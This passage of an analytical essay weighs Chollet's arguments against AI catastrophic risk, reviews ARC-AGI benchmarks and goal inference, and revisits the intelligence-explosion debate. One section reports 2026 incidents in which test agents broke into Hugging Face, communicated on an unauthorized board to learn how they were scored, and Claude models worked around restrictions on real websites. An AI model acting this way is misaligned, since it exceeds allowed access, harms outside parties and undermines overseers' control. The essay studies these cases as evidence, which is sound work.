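Chollet told Patel that training a larger model on more data gives it more ready-made procedures, which add to its skill but not to its intelligence. One example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with unusual ones such as nine. A system that had learned the general method would handle any shift equally well.

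Chollet was discussing progress toward AGI here, not danger, but his remarks suggest a second argument against catastrophic risk. The argument is that causing human extinction would take intelligence, and current models have hardly any, so they cannot cause it.

One problem with Chollet's view is that doing great harm may require only skill. Chollet told Patel that a machine can reach any level of skill at any task without intelligence, if someone can describe the problem and its solution precisely enough. This applies to harmful tasks too. He also said that many insects live by fixed programs in their genes and don't need to learn anything. Mosquitoes come close to this, and they spread malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year.

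His own definition leads to the same conclusion. The quick and slow learners in the worked example might end up with the same skill program, despite their different scores. If the task had been breaking into computers, both would have done the same harm. Chollet also assumes that skill is enough to do harm when he warns about manipulation. In 2019 he said that AI "even in its current state" could make mass psychological control possible, though he considered the AI of that time very inefficient at learning.

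He has a better reply if the question is only about extinction. A fixed program does badly when conditions change, and people under attack change them. For example, people hang mosquito nets and drain swamps, and ordinary players found ways to beat OpenAI Five within days. To destroy humanity, a system would have to keep winning against a great many people looking for ways to stop it, and memorized skill would prepare it poorly for that.

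How much this protects people depends partly on whether they have time to learn from a loss. The players who beat OpenAI Five could lose a game, study what had gone wrong and try again, but people might not get a second chance against an engineered pandemic. A malicious user could also supply the adaptability that a model lacked, and use the model only for what it had learned well. And developers keep training new models, including on tasks that the old ones failed. Chollet would call this buying skill with data, but a model trained this way can do as much damage as one that learned the same skill efficiently.

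The claim that models have almost no intelligence also needs regular review. Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting to new tasks. He doubted that one would score 80 percent on his ARC puzzles within a year, but said that if one did so without training aimed at the test, the field would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 using a very large amount of computation. Its training had included public ARC puzzles, but Chollet accepted that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He still saw a large gap between machines and people. Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, published in March 2026 around the launch of ARC-AGI-3, says he has long argued that current models are limited in new situations. Even if he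 was right about the models available then, an argument for safety based on their limitations might not apply to their successors.

### What agents did with assigned tasks in 2026

Two reports from 2026 describe AI agents that worked on assigned tasks in ways their developers had not intended. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. Many had also communicated on an unauthorized message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

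In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

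These reports count against the idea that people determine what AI does simply by choosing how to use it. People chose the tasks, but the agents used methods their developers did not want. Knowing how an evaluation is scored would help an agent that sought a good score for almost any reason, much as staying switched on helps Leahy's robot. The incidents therefore support the claims that a stated task can leave out what people meant and can give a system reasons to do things nobody asked for.

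A defender of Chollet could reply that intelligence alone still did nothing. Developers had given the agents tasks, tools and access to the outside world, and Anthropic responded by removing some of that access. This description is fair and fits his view that danger comes from what people add to intelligence. But Chollet worries mostly about companies and governments that want to manipulate people or profit from their attention, whereas these developers were trying to find out what their own systems could do.

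The incidents have not persuaded every skeptic. In October 2026 the computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan discussed with Lehmann (2026) what they did and did not show, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Neither incident came close to threatening human survival, and reports that focus on failures do not show how often agents behave this way.

The reports also give little evidence about the agents' final goals. One agent might want a high score for its own sake, and another might want to finish the task. A third might have learned in training to keep going when blocked, with no aim that lasts beyond the task. All three could take part in the same break-in. The reports do not directly support the orthogonality thesis either, because the agents came from two companies and were not a sample of agents with many different final goals.

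Researchers could learn more by separating the aim of finishing a task from the aim of scoring well, which usually go together. They could give an agent reason to believe that nobody would score its work, and see whether it still looked for the scoring rules. Or they could offer it a way to finish the task properly that would lower its score. An agent that chose this option in many different settings would probably not be aiming at the score, though it might still want to finish the task only as a means to something else.

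## Whether working out the goal is part of intelligence: the ARC benchmarks

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how somebody would score their work. ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark that applies Chollet's definition, requires a similar skill, used legitimately. A system has to play an unfamiliar game without being told how to win. If working out what counts as success is part of intelligence, whether goals belong in Chollet's measure depends on whether the system has to discover a goal that somebody else has fixed, which is goal inference, or decide for itself what to aim at, which is goal choice.

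### Puzzles that give the goal by example

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with his 2019 paper, consists of puzzles on colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, in which the second grid is the right answer to the first. It then gets a new grid and has two attempts to draw the answer. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colors (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

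In one of the public puzzles, every starting grid is three cells by three, and every answer is nine by nine, made up of nine blocks the size of the starting grid. Wherever the starting grid has a colored cell, the matching block contains a copy of the whole starting grid, and the other blocks are empty. If only the top-left and center cells are red, the answer has a copy of that pattern in its top-left block and another in its center block, for four red cells in all. Someone who thought the aim was to enlarge the picture would turn each red cell into a solid red block and end up with 18 red cells. The solver has to rule this out from the examples, because no instruction does.

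ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but has more complicated rules. A puzzle may take several steps, or the solver may have to treat part of the grid as a symbol. For example, the number of holes in a shape might indicate what color it should become. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

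The designers limit priors by relying only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry. Children usually have this knowledge before they are four. The designers limit experience by giving every puzzle its own rule and only a few examples. They also checked that people could solve the puzzles. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them solved every one. More than 400 people without special training tried ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and at least two of them solved each puzzle the designers kept.

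Goal inference has been part of Chollet's measure from the start. The example grids are the learner's experience, which it uses to work out what the scoring function rewards. A solver may think of another rule that fits all the examples, and may even find it more elegant, but the puzzle's author has already decided which answer is right.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 25, 2026) describes games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, click a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and even conventions such as green meaning go.

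ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the game ls20 as a map on which the player has to bring a matching symbol to an object. The symbol must change several times before it matches. A newcomer might press some keys, see a block move, run into something that alters the symbol, and only then notice a similar symbol elsewhere on the map. In another game, vc33, the player changes the volume of several objects until they reach particular heights.

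Each game has a series of levels. The first is easy enough that a player may win it by accident, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Reaching the next level is the main sign that the player has done something right. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that a model gets only a text version of the grid and the number of its current level. Nobody tells it how ARC Prize will score it, and it cannot see its score as it plays.

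The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. If it is 10 actions and the system takes 20, the system scores 25 percent. With 50 actions it scores 4 percent, and ARC Prize stops a run at about that point to save money. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths. A system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 percent. If it took twice as many actions as people on those levels, it would score 10 percent.

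ARC-AGI-3 counts actions as a practical substitute for measuring experience. It counts only moves that affect the game, so time spent thinking does not change the score. Chollet's formula counts only relevant new information as experience, so a wasted move that reveals nothing would not add to experience there, although it lowers the score in ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans score 100 percent therefore means that some people could finish each game, not that a typical person could finish them all.

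The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which are deliberately easier. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test commercial models through their makers' online services, which carries a small risk that the games leak. The last 55 are fully private and are used for the official competition. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones so that practicing on the public set would help less. Their test of novelty resembles Chollet's use of program length. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

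### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

At launch, ARC Prize reported that frontier AI scored 0.26 percent on the new benchmark. The best model in its April paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that both figures are now far out of date.

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | Thousands of dollars per puzzle |
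| November 2025 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 per puzzle |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | Not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 for the set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's setup | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $18,817 for the set |
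| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's setup | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Not listed |

The o3 result was expensive because the model worked on each puzzle for so long. ARC Prize first estimated that a cheaper setting, which scored 75.7 percent, cost about $20 a puzzle. The run that scored 87.5 percent used 172 times as much computation.

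Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard one, the model writes its own notes and later has access only to those notes. In the other, which uses features designed by the model's provider, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in its provider's setup. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2 percent.

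GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. By the benchmark's own measure, a machine now learns these games more efficiently than people do. But the better September run cost about $340 a game for the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula does not reflect this difference because it leaves out computation.

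The results on the older puzzles are harder to interpret. ARC Prize sends models the grids as numbers, without mentioning colors or the name of the benchmark. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly labeled 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. A company could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, intentionally or not. A high score would then partly reflect priors, which the benchmark was meant to keep equal. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make such training harder, but a company could still train a model on large numbers of invented games.

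ARC Prize does not consider Astra's result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and what it calls "closed-ended" goals. Even so, the result removes one reason for thinking that today's machines can't work out goals, since the best systems can usually find a goal that someone has hidden in a small, orderly world.

### Systems that pursued the wrong goal

Models were much worse at this in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should use these actions to copy the pattern in the corner of the screen.

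Opus formed the wrong goal in cn04. By its 23rd move it had found a useful way to rotate and place shapes. It then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the aim, and by its 60th move it was treating changes in the top row as progress. It planned and acted toward an outcome, as an agent with a goal does, but the designer had given that outcome no value.

A mistaken goal could also come from training. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, an arcade game in which the player destroys bricks with a bouncing ball. Breakout has a known goal, so mistaking ls20 for it would also mean getting the goal of ls20 wrong. The two models also named Tetris, Frogger, Pong and several other games while trying to explain what they saw.

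A model could win a level with a wrong theory of the game and carry the mistake into the next level. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. As with the training grids in which the largest object was always blue, a wrong theory had worked until the situation changed.

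In these failures, a player may have misunderstood how the game works, what counts as winning, or both. The score does not separate these problems, but researchers could do so by telling half the players the win condition. If informed players needed 40 actions on average and the others needed 60, discovering the goal would account for about 20 of the 60. ARC Prize does not report such a comparison. Unlike the score, its replays include the model's reasoning, which suggests that Opus misunderstood the goal of cn04 rather than rejecting it.

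Poor memory may explain some of the failures. A player who forgets why a target seemed promising can easily drift to another one, as Opus did in cn04. Astra scored higher when its earlier reasoning was available, which fits this explanation, and OpenAI had already tripled an older model's score by changing how much it could remember.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software has a model write its theory of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. The theory includes a guess about what counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games with this software and 13 percent without it. The model already had most of the abilities it needed, but it had not been testing its guesses systematically.

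Such software doesn't help in every game. In ARC Prize's own tests, a program written by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97 percent on a version of one game but left it at zero on another. The researchers had designed the program using three of the public games, so some of the intelligence behind the higher score was probably theirs.

### What ARC Prize means by goal-setting

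In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize lists goal-setting as one of four parts of the intelligence it wants to measure, along with exploration, modeling, and planning and execution. It defines goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without explicit instructions. The agent has to decide what to target, guided partly by "its own intrinsic drive". On its own, this language suggests that the agent chooses what to want rather than only inferring a goal.

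The rest of the paper describes something narrower. The agent has to infer each game's win conditions, which the designer has already written into the code. ARC Prize also gives every model the same short prompt, which includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." So the player chooses only the intermediate goals, such as going first to the place on the map that changes the symbol.

A system playing vc33 might work out how to control the heights of all the objects, prefer equal heights to the uneven ones the designer specified, and level the objects. Like the learner that always submits the smallest object, it would score zero, because only the designer's win condition counts.

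ARC Prize's other descriptions mostly fit the narrow reading. In the 2025 preview, it asked whether a player can set its own "intermediate goals, even if the ultimate goal is unknown". That ultimate goal already exists, and the player has to find it. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize wrote that an agent must "discover what winning looks like", which again implies that somebody has already decided what counts as winning. By September 2026, ARC Prize no longer mentioned an intrinsic drive when describing goal-setting. It wrote that agents must identify target states "with only sparse rewards".

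An older web page, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, and the January 2026 report by Chollet and colleagues both list "alignment" among the abilities the games would test. Neither explains the word, and the April paper does not include it among its four parts. In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system has the aims its developers intended. A game can test whether a system identifies what the game's designer wanted. These games do not test whether the system would pursue that aim without an instruction to win, or when it had something else to gain.

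The benchmark therefore tests goal inference and the choice of intermediate goals. It leaves the choice of final goals untested.

### Whether curiosity blurs the line

There is a good case that goal inference and goal choice cannot be separated so sharply. When a game begins, the player has no evidence about how to win, and it may need many moves to get any. A system indifferent among all outcomes would have no reason to press one key rather than another. The player must therefore prefer some situations to others before it knows which ones count toward winning. Curiosity can provide that preference, and a curious player wants to find things out whether or not they turn out to be useful.

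The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition worked much like this. StochasticGoose, built by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those more often. In vc33 it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Although it had no theory of how to win, it completed 18 levels, more than any other entry, and scored 12.58 percent. Favoring actions likely to change the screen was enough to find many of the designers' goals, though it took more than 250,000 actions.

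People may also rely on their own sense of what is worth doing. A gap in a pattern seems to need filling, and two similar shapes seem to belong together. The designers are people with much the same tastes, and they kept only games that other people could solve. A player who shares those tastes may try the right thing because it seems attractive, without considering what the designer had in mind. In that case, it is hard to tell whether the player inferred the goal or already had it.

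Even so, the scoring rewards curiosity only as a means. Suppose people need 20 actions for a level. A system that already knows how to win but takes another 20 actions to look around scores (20/40)², or 25 percent. On the first of five levels, it loses 5 percent of the total for the game, and what it learns may save actions later. On the last level it loses 25 percent and has no later level in which to use what it learned. A system that valued discovery for its own sake would therefore tend to do worse than one that stopped exploring when it no longer improved its score.

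A player also doesn't need to share the designer's tastes. An anthropologist can work out the rules of a game without wanting to play it, and a model trained on a huge amount of human writing has plenty of evidence about what people find satisfying. If people like to complete patterns, a good first guess is that the goal is to complete one. A system could learn this about people without liking patterns itself, and its score would be the same.

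The case for blurring the line between intelligence and goals is stronger as a claim about how machines acquire goals. A system trained to be curious, because curiosity helps it explore, might also seek novelty when nobody wants it to. Whether this happens is an empirical question about training, which ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle because it tests only how a finished system plays.

### What a test of goal choice would need

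According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. But inventing a solution is different from choosing a problem. An engineer whose employer asks for a quieter engine may have to invent something without having any say in the goal.

Chollet's 2019 paper also goes further toward letting machines choose tasks. Writing puzzles by hand is slow, and people may produce too little variety. A fixed program that generated puzzles would also have limits, and developers could work out how it operated. Chollet suggested a "teacher" program that keeps learning as it sets tasks for "student" programs. It would look for tasks that were new and difficult for a particular student but still within reach, and find harder ones as the student improved. To keep the tasks from becoming repetitive, the teacher should also draw on an outside source of complexity,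 such as the real world.

The student in this scheme has no more choice than a player of ARC-AGI-3. The teacher chooses tasks, but programmers have told it what to look for. The proposal becomes more relevant to goal choice if one system is both teacher and student and sets its own tasks.

Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues study systems of this kind, which they call autotelic agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Such an agent invents possible goals, picks one, practices it, and judges for itself whether it has succeeded. In their formal account, a goal includes a function that measures how far the agent has achieved it. This function plays the same role as Chollet's scoring function but is inside the agent.

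An autotelic agent needs a way to choose which goal to practice. Rewarding it for surprise works badly, because it may get stuck on anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static. One remedy is to choose goals by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate has changed recently. Suppose a robot's success rate has risen from 98 to 99 percent at touching a wall and from 20 to 45 percent at stacking two blocks, and has stayed at 10 percent at predicting the static. Its learning progress is 1, 25 and 0 percentage points, so it practices stacking. When it gets good at stacking, its progress slows and it moves on to another goal.

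In a 2020 experiment, Colas and colleagues put an agent called IMAGINE in a simulated room with plants, animals and other objects. A simulated partner described in simple sentences what the agent had done. The agent then recombined the words into new sentences and used them as goals. For example, after learning to grow animals by bringing them food or water, it invented the goal of growing a plant. At first it brought plants both food and water. With practice it brought water more often, which was right because food did not make the plants grow.

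The agent did choose this goal, since nobody gave it that task. But the researchers had decided that it should invent goals from sentences, chosen the partner's vocabulary, and written the rule for combining words. An agent that follows learning progress likewise chooses what to practice, but its overall aim of learning as much as possible comes from its programmers.

Colas and Oudeyer also worked with Julien Pourcel on a system for ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe it as training a language model on records of its own attempts. A program that fails to solve one puzzle is a correct solution to some other puzzle, so the system can turn its failures into new tasks and practice on them. This improved results by up to 52 percent. The invented tasks counted as useful because they helped the system solve Chollet's puzzles.

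Scoring an agent's choice of goals is harder than letting it choose. An evaluator might count how often the agent achieves the goals it sets itself, but an agent whose only goal was to stand still would get a perfect score. Requiring the goals to be difficult would prevent this, but then the evaluator has to decide how much to reward difficulty. The evaluator could also let the agent do as it liked in a new world for a thousand moves and then give it surprise tasks, but this would reward agents whose goals had happened to prepare them for the tasks the evaluator chose. A panel of judges could instead rate how interesting or worthwhile the goals are, but the judges' values would then determine the score. All of these methods bring back a standard from outside the agent.

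The type of standard matters for the orthogonality thesis. If the score depends on what the agent wants, an agent that wants only paperclips may lose points for that, however well it learns and plans. Intelligence would then require good goals by definition, and we would learn nothing from this about which machines are possible. If the evaluator instead judges only how the agent handles its goals, such as whether it picks ones it can learn from and drops hopeless ones, an agent that wants to build and one that wants to demolish could score equally well. The score would again give no information about what either agent wants.

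Researchers could learn more by observing the choices without scoring them. They could put many capable systems in worlds with no levels and no win condition, and record which outcomes each one kept bringing about. They could then block a system's usual route to an outcome. If it found another, that would suggest it was pursuing the outcome rather than repeating a routine. If equally efficient learners pursued very different outcomes, that would be some evidence that learning ability does not determine goals, at least among the systems tested.

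If the systems all pursued similar goals, the cause might be similar training. For example, language models might treat any unfamiliar grid as a game to win because their training data includes so much text about games. Deleting "Your goal is to win" from ARC Prize's prompt would be an easy first experiment.

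## Whether intelligence tied to a situation can improve itself explosively

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer trained a system on its own failed attempts at ARC puzzles, and it improved itself in a small way. Good's intelligence explosion would require machines to improve themselves repeatedly and ever faster. In November 2017, Chollet published an essay against the idea, titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He later softened "impossibility" to "implausibility".

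The scenario he had in mind starts with a "seed AI", a program slightly better than people at solving problems of all kinds. Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term in 1998. In December 2017 he answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI. He aimed to show that Chollet's arguments fail, not that an explosion will happen.

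### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

In the essay, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He wrote that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. He cited the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems.

A small case shows why the theorem is true. Someone watches three coin flips and has to predict the fourth. Four flips can come out in 16 ways. For each of the eight possible beginnings, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails, so any prediction rule is right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases. "Same as last time", "the opposite of last time" and "always heads" all do equally well. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version for search and optimization:

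Σ P(results | f, m, A) = Σ P(results | f, m, B)

The sum runs over every possible problem f. A and B are any two search methods, and m is the number of different solutions each one tries. Over all problems, both methods are equally likely to get any given set of results, so if A does better than B on some problems, it must do worse on others.

The sum gives every problem equal weight, and Yudkowsky's main reply is that some problems are more likely than others in our world. If all sequences of coin flips were equally likely, even after a thousand heads in a row the next flip would be as likely to be tails as heads. Nobody could learn from experience in such a world. In ours, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times in a row will probably come up heads again.

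Yudkowsky uses Laplace's rule of succession to show how one method can be more general than another. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is the best possible if the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, but Laplace's rule soon does almost as well. After 73 heads in 100 flips, it gives 74/102, or about 73 percent. If the coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time, then after 7 heads in 100 flips Laplace's rule gives 8/102, or about 8 percent, while the fixed rule still gives 73 percent. Laplace's rule works for a coin with any constant bias, with little disadvantage beyond some poor guesses at the beginning.

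People are more general than Laplace's rule. If a coin keeps repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, whereas a person soon predicts each flip correctly. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than people in the same way. One commenter in a forum discussion of the essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that a superintelligent machine would be helpless in a completely random universe but only has to outperform people in this one.

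Yudkowsky is right that the theorem rules out a method that beats all others at everything, but doesn't rule out one that beats people at everything they do, including AI research. Chollet is still right in his weaker claim that any learner relies on assumptions that suit some problems better than others. How many problems one set of assumptions can cover is an empirical question.

### Bodies, childhoods and culture

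Chollet also argued that a mind develops only in the right body and surroundings. He imagined putting a newborn human brain in an octopus's body and doubted that it would survive more than a few days, because the brain is built for a body with hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago might have known only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. Chollet concluded that improving a brain by itself is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not make the rest of the factory work faster.

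Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it needs a lot. Taking three days to learn to control an octopus's body would hardly slow an AI down. He also thinks the case of isolated children is weaker evidence than it seems. Human children nearly always grow up among people, so natural selection didn't favor minds that could develop without company, but engineers might be able to build one.

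Yudkowsky's strongest evidence is AlphaGo Zero. Human Go players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players, and DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo on human games too. AlphaGo Zero, which came out less than two years later, started with only the rules, played against itself, and within three days was far better than any human. He asks why a more general program could not similarly overtake human knowledge of how to reason and do science.

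One reason is that a machine can play millions of games of Go in a few days, and every game ends with a clear result. Medical researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover or die. AI research falls in between, because small experiments run quickly and have measurable results, while a large training run can take months.

AlphaGo Zero needed an enormous amount of practice, so Chollet would not count it as especially intelligent. But a machine that became skilled at AI research in the same way could build better machines.

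### Whether one mind could do the work of a civilization

No person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI, using books, computers and the work of countless people. He wrote that these AIs could not develop AI greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can".

Chollet found support in the lives of people with very high IQs, who rarely achieve anything in proportion to their scores. In his 2019 interview with Fridman, he said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who responded to the essay on his blog, partly agrees and mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who had little influence as an adult.

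Yudkowsky replies that people are too similar for this comparison to set a limit. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, nor did it run ten thousand times faster. The smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but that does not show that humans could not reach the Moon.

Barak argues that scientific discovery would speed up if someone could simulate a population of average people that was larger than today's and thought faster. This seems to me the best answer to Chollet's claim about individuals, because civilization's advantages over a single person are numbers, time and tools, and a company could give machines all three by running many fast copies.

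But the copies might not work together well. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together over the internet with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that one strong mind can defeat many weaker ones. The game is also a reason to doubt that a million copies of a machine would do a million times the work.

### Whether self-improvement has to slow down

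Chollet's remaining argument is that self-improving systems are already common and none of them has improved explosively. Robots help to make better robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and investors put their profits back into the market. His main example is science, since scientists use its results to do more science. He wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous fifty years, even though there were many more scientists.

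He attributed this to friction. As knowledge grows, researchers train longer, specialize more narrowly, and find it harder to keep up with one another. In a clip from the Fridman interview, Chollet says that whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He also compares science to a market in which an unusually easy discovery attracts attention until the easy discoveries run out.

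In their replies, Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about whether scientific progress has been linear. Barak thinks it has been accelerating, because physics leads to better computers and computers help people do physics. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear but blames badly run institutions, which a single well-organized machine would not have. The disagreement is partly due to the lack of an agreed unit for scientific progress.

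Yudkowsky's other counterexample is the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time despite bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system can grow exponentially. But it doesn't show that an explosion is likely, because exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a separate case based on growth rates. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, but disputes the further claim that they would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In Bostrom's model of an explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months,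 grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom's model has only two ingredients:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of good design work that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that work a given improvement takes. Suppose the machine does all the design work itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, which starts at 1. The result then depends on what happens to recalcitrance. The numbers here are invented:

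| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Intelligence after each round | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Linear |
| Stays the same | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion | 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 | Faster than exponential |

The linear progress Chollet expects is therefore a special case, in which improvements become harder exactly as fast as the machine becomes more capable. His comparison with a market might explain why human science progresses linearly, since scientists can move from one field to another, but he gives no reason why a machine working on its own design should also progress linearly. Bostrom, however, needs recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine, to fall, and Thorstad finds Bostrom's evidence for that weak. Bostrom reasons from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as if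 chipmakers had achieved it with constant effort, but each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He adds that the shortage of easy discoveries comes from the problem itself, so it would affect machines as well as people.

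This is probably true, but it may not be enough to prevent rapid growth. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took about 15 percent more effort than the one before. If machines did the research, and each doubling of computing power let a company run twice as many of them, the available effort would double each time while the effort needed rose by only 15 percent. Each doubling would then take little more than half as long as the last. Real chip research could not keep up this pace for long, because companies also have to build the factories. Thorstad notes that new plants cost billions of dollars and that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.

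Bottlenecks are therefore a better objection than the shortage of easy ideas. If a share s of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine tenths of the steps can run faster. However fast they become, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast as before.

Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. The formula gives that speedup if waiting makes up only about 2 percent of the work. If waiting made up half the work, progress would be about twice as fast. If it made up 10 percent, progress would be about ten times faster, so a bottleneck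 that prevents unlimited acceleration could still allow a decade of progress in a year.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in performance on weather prediction and several other tasks. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

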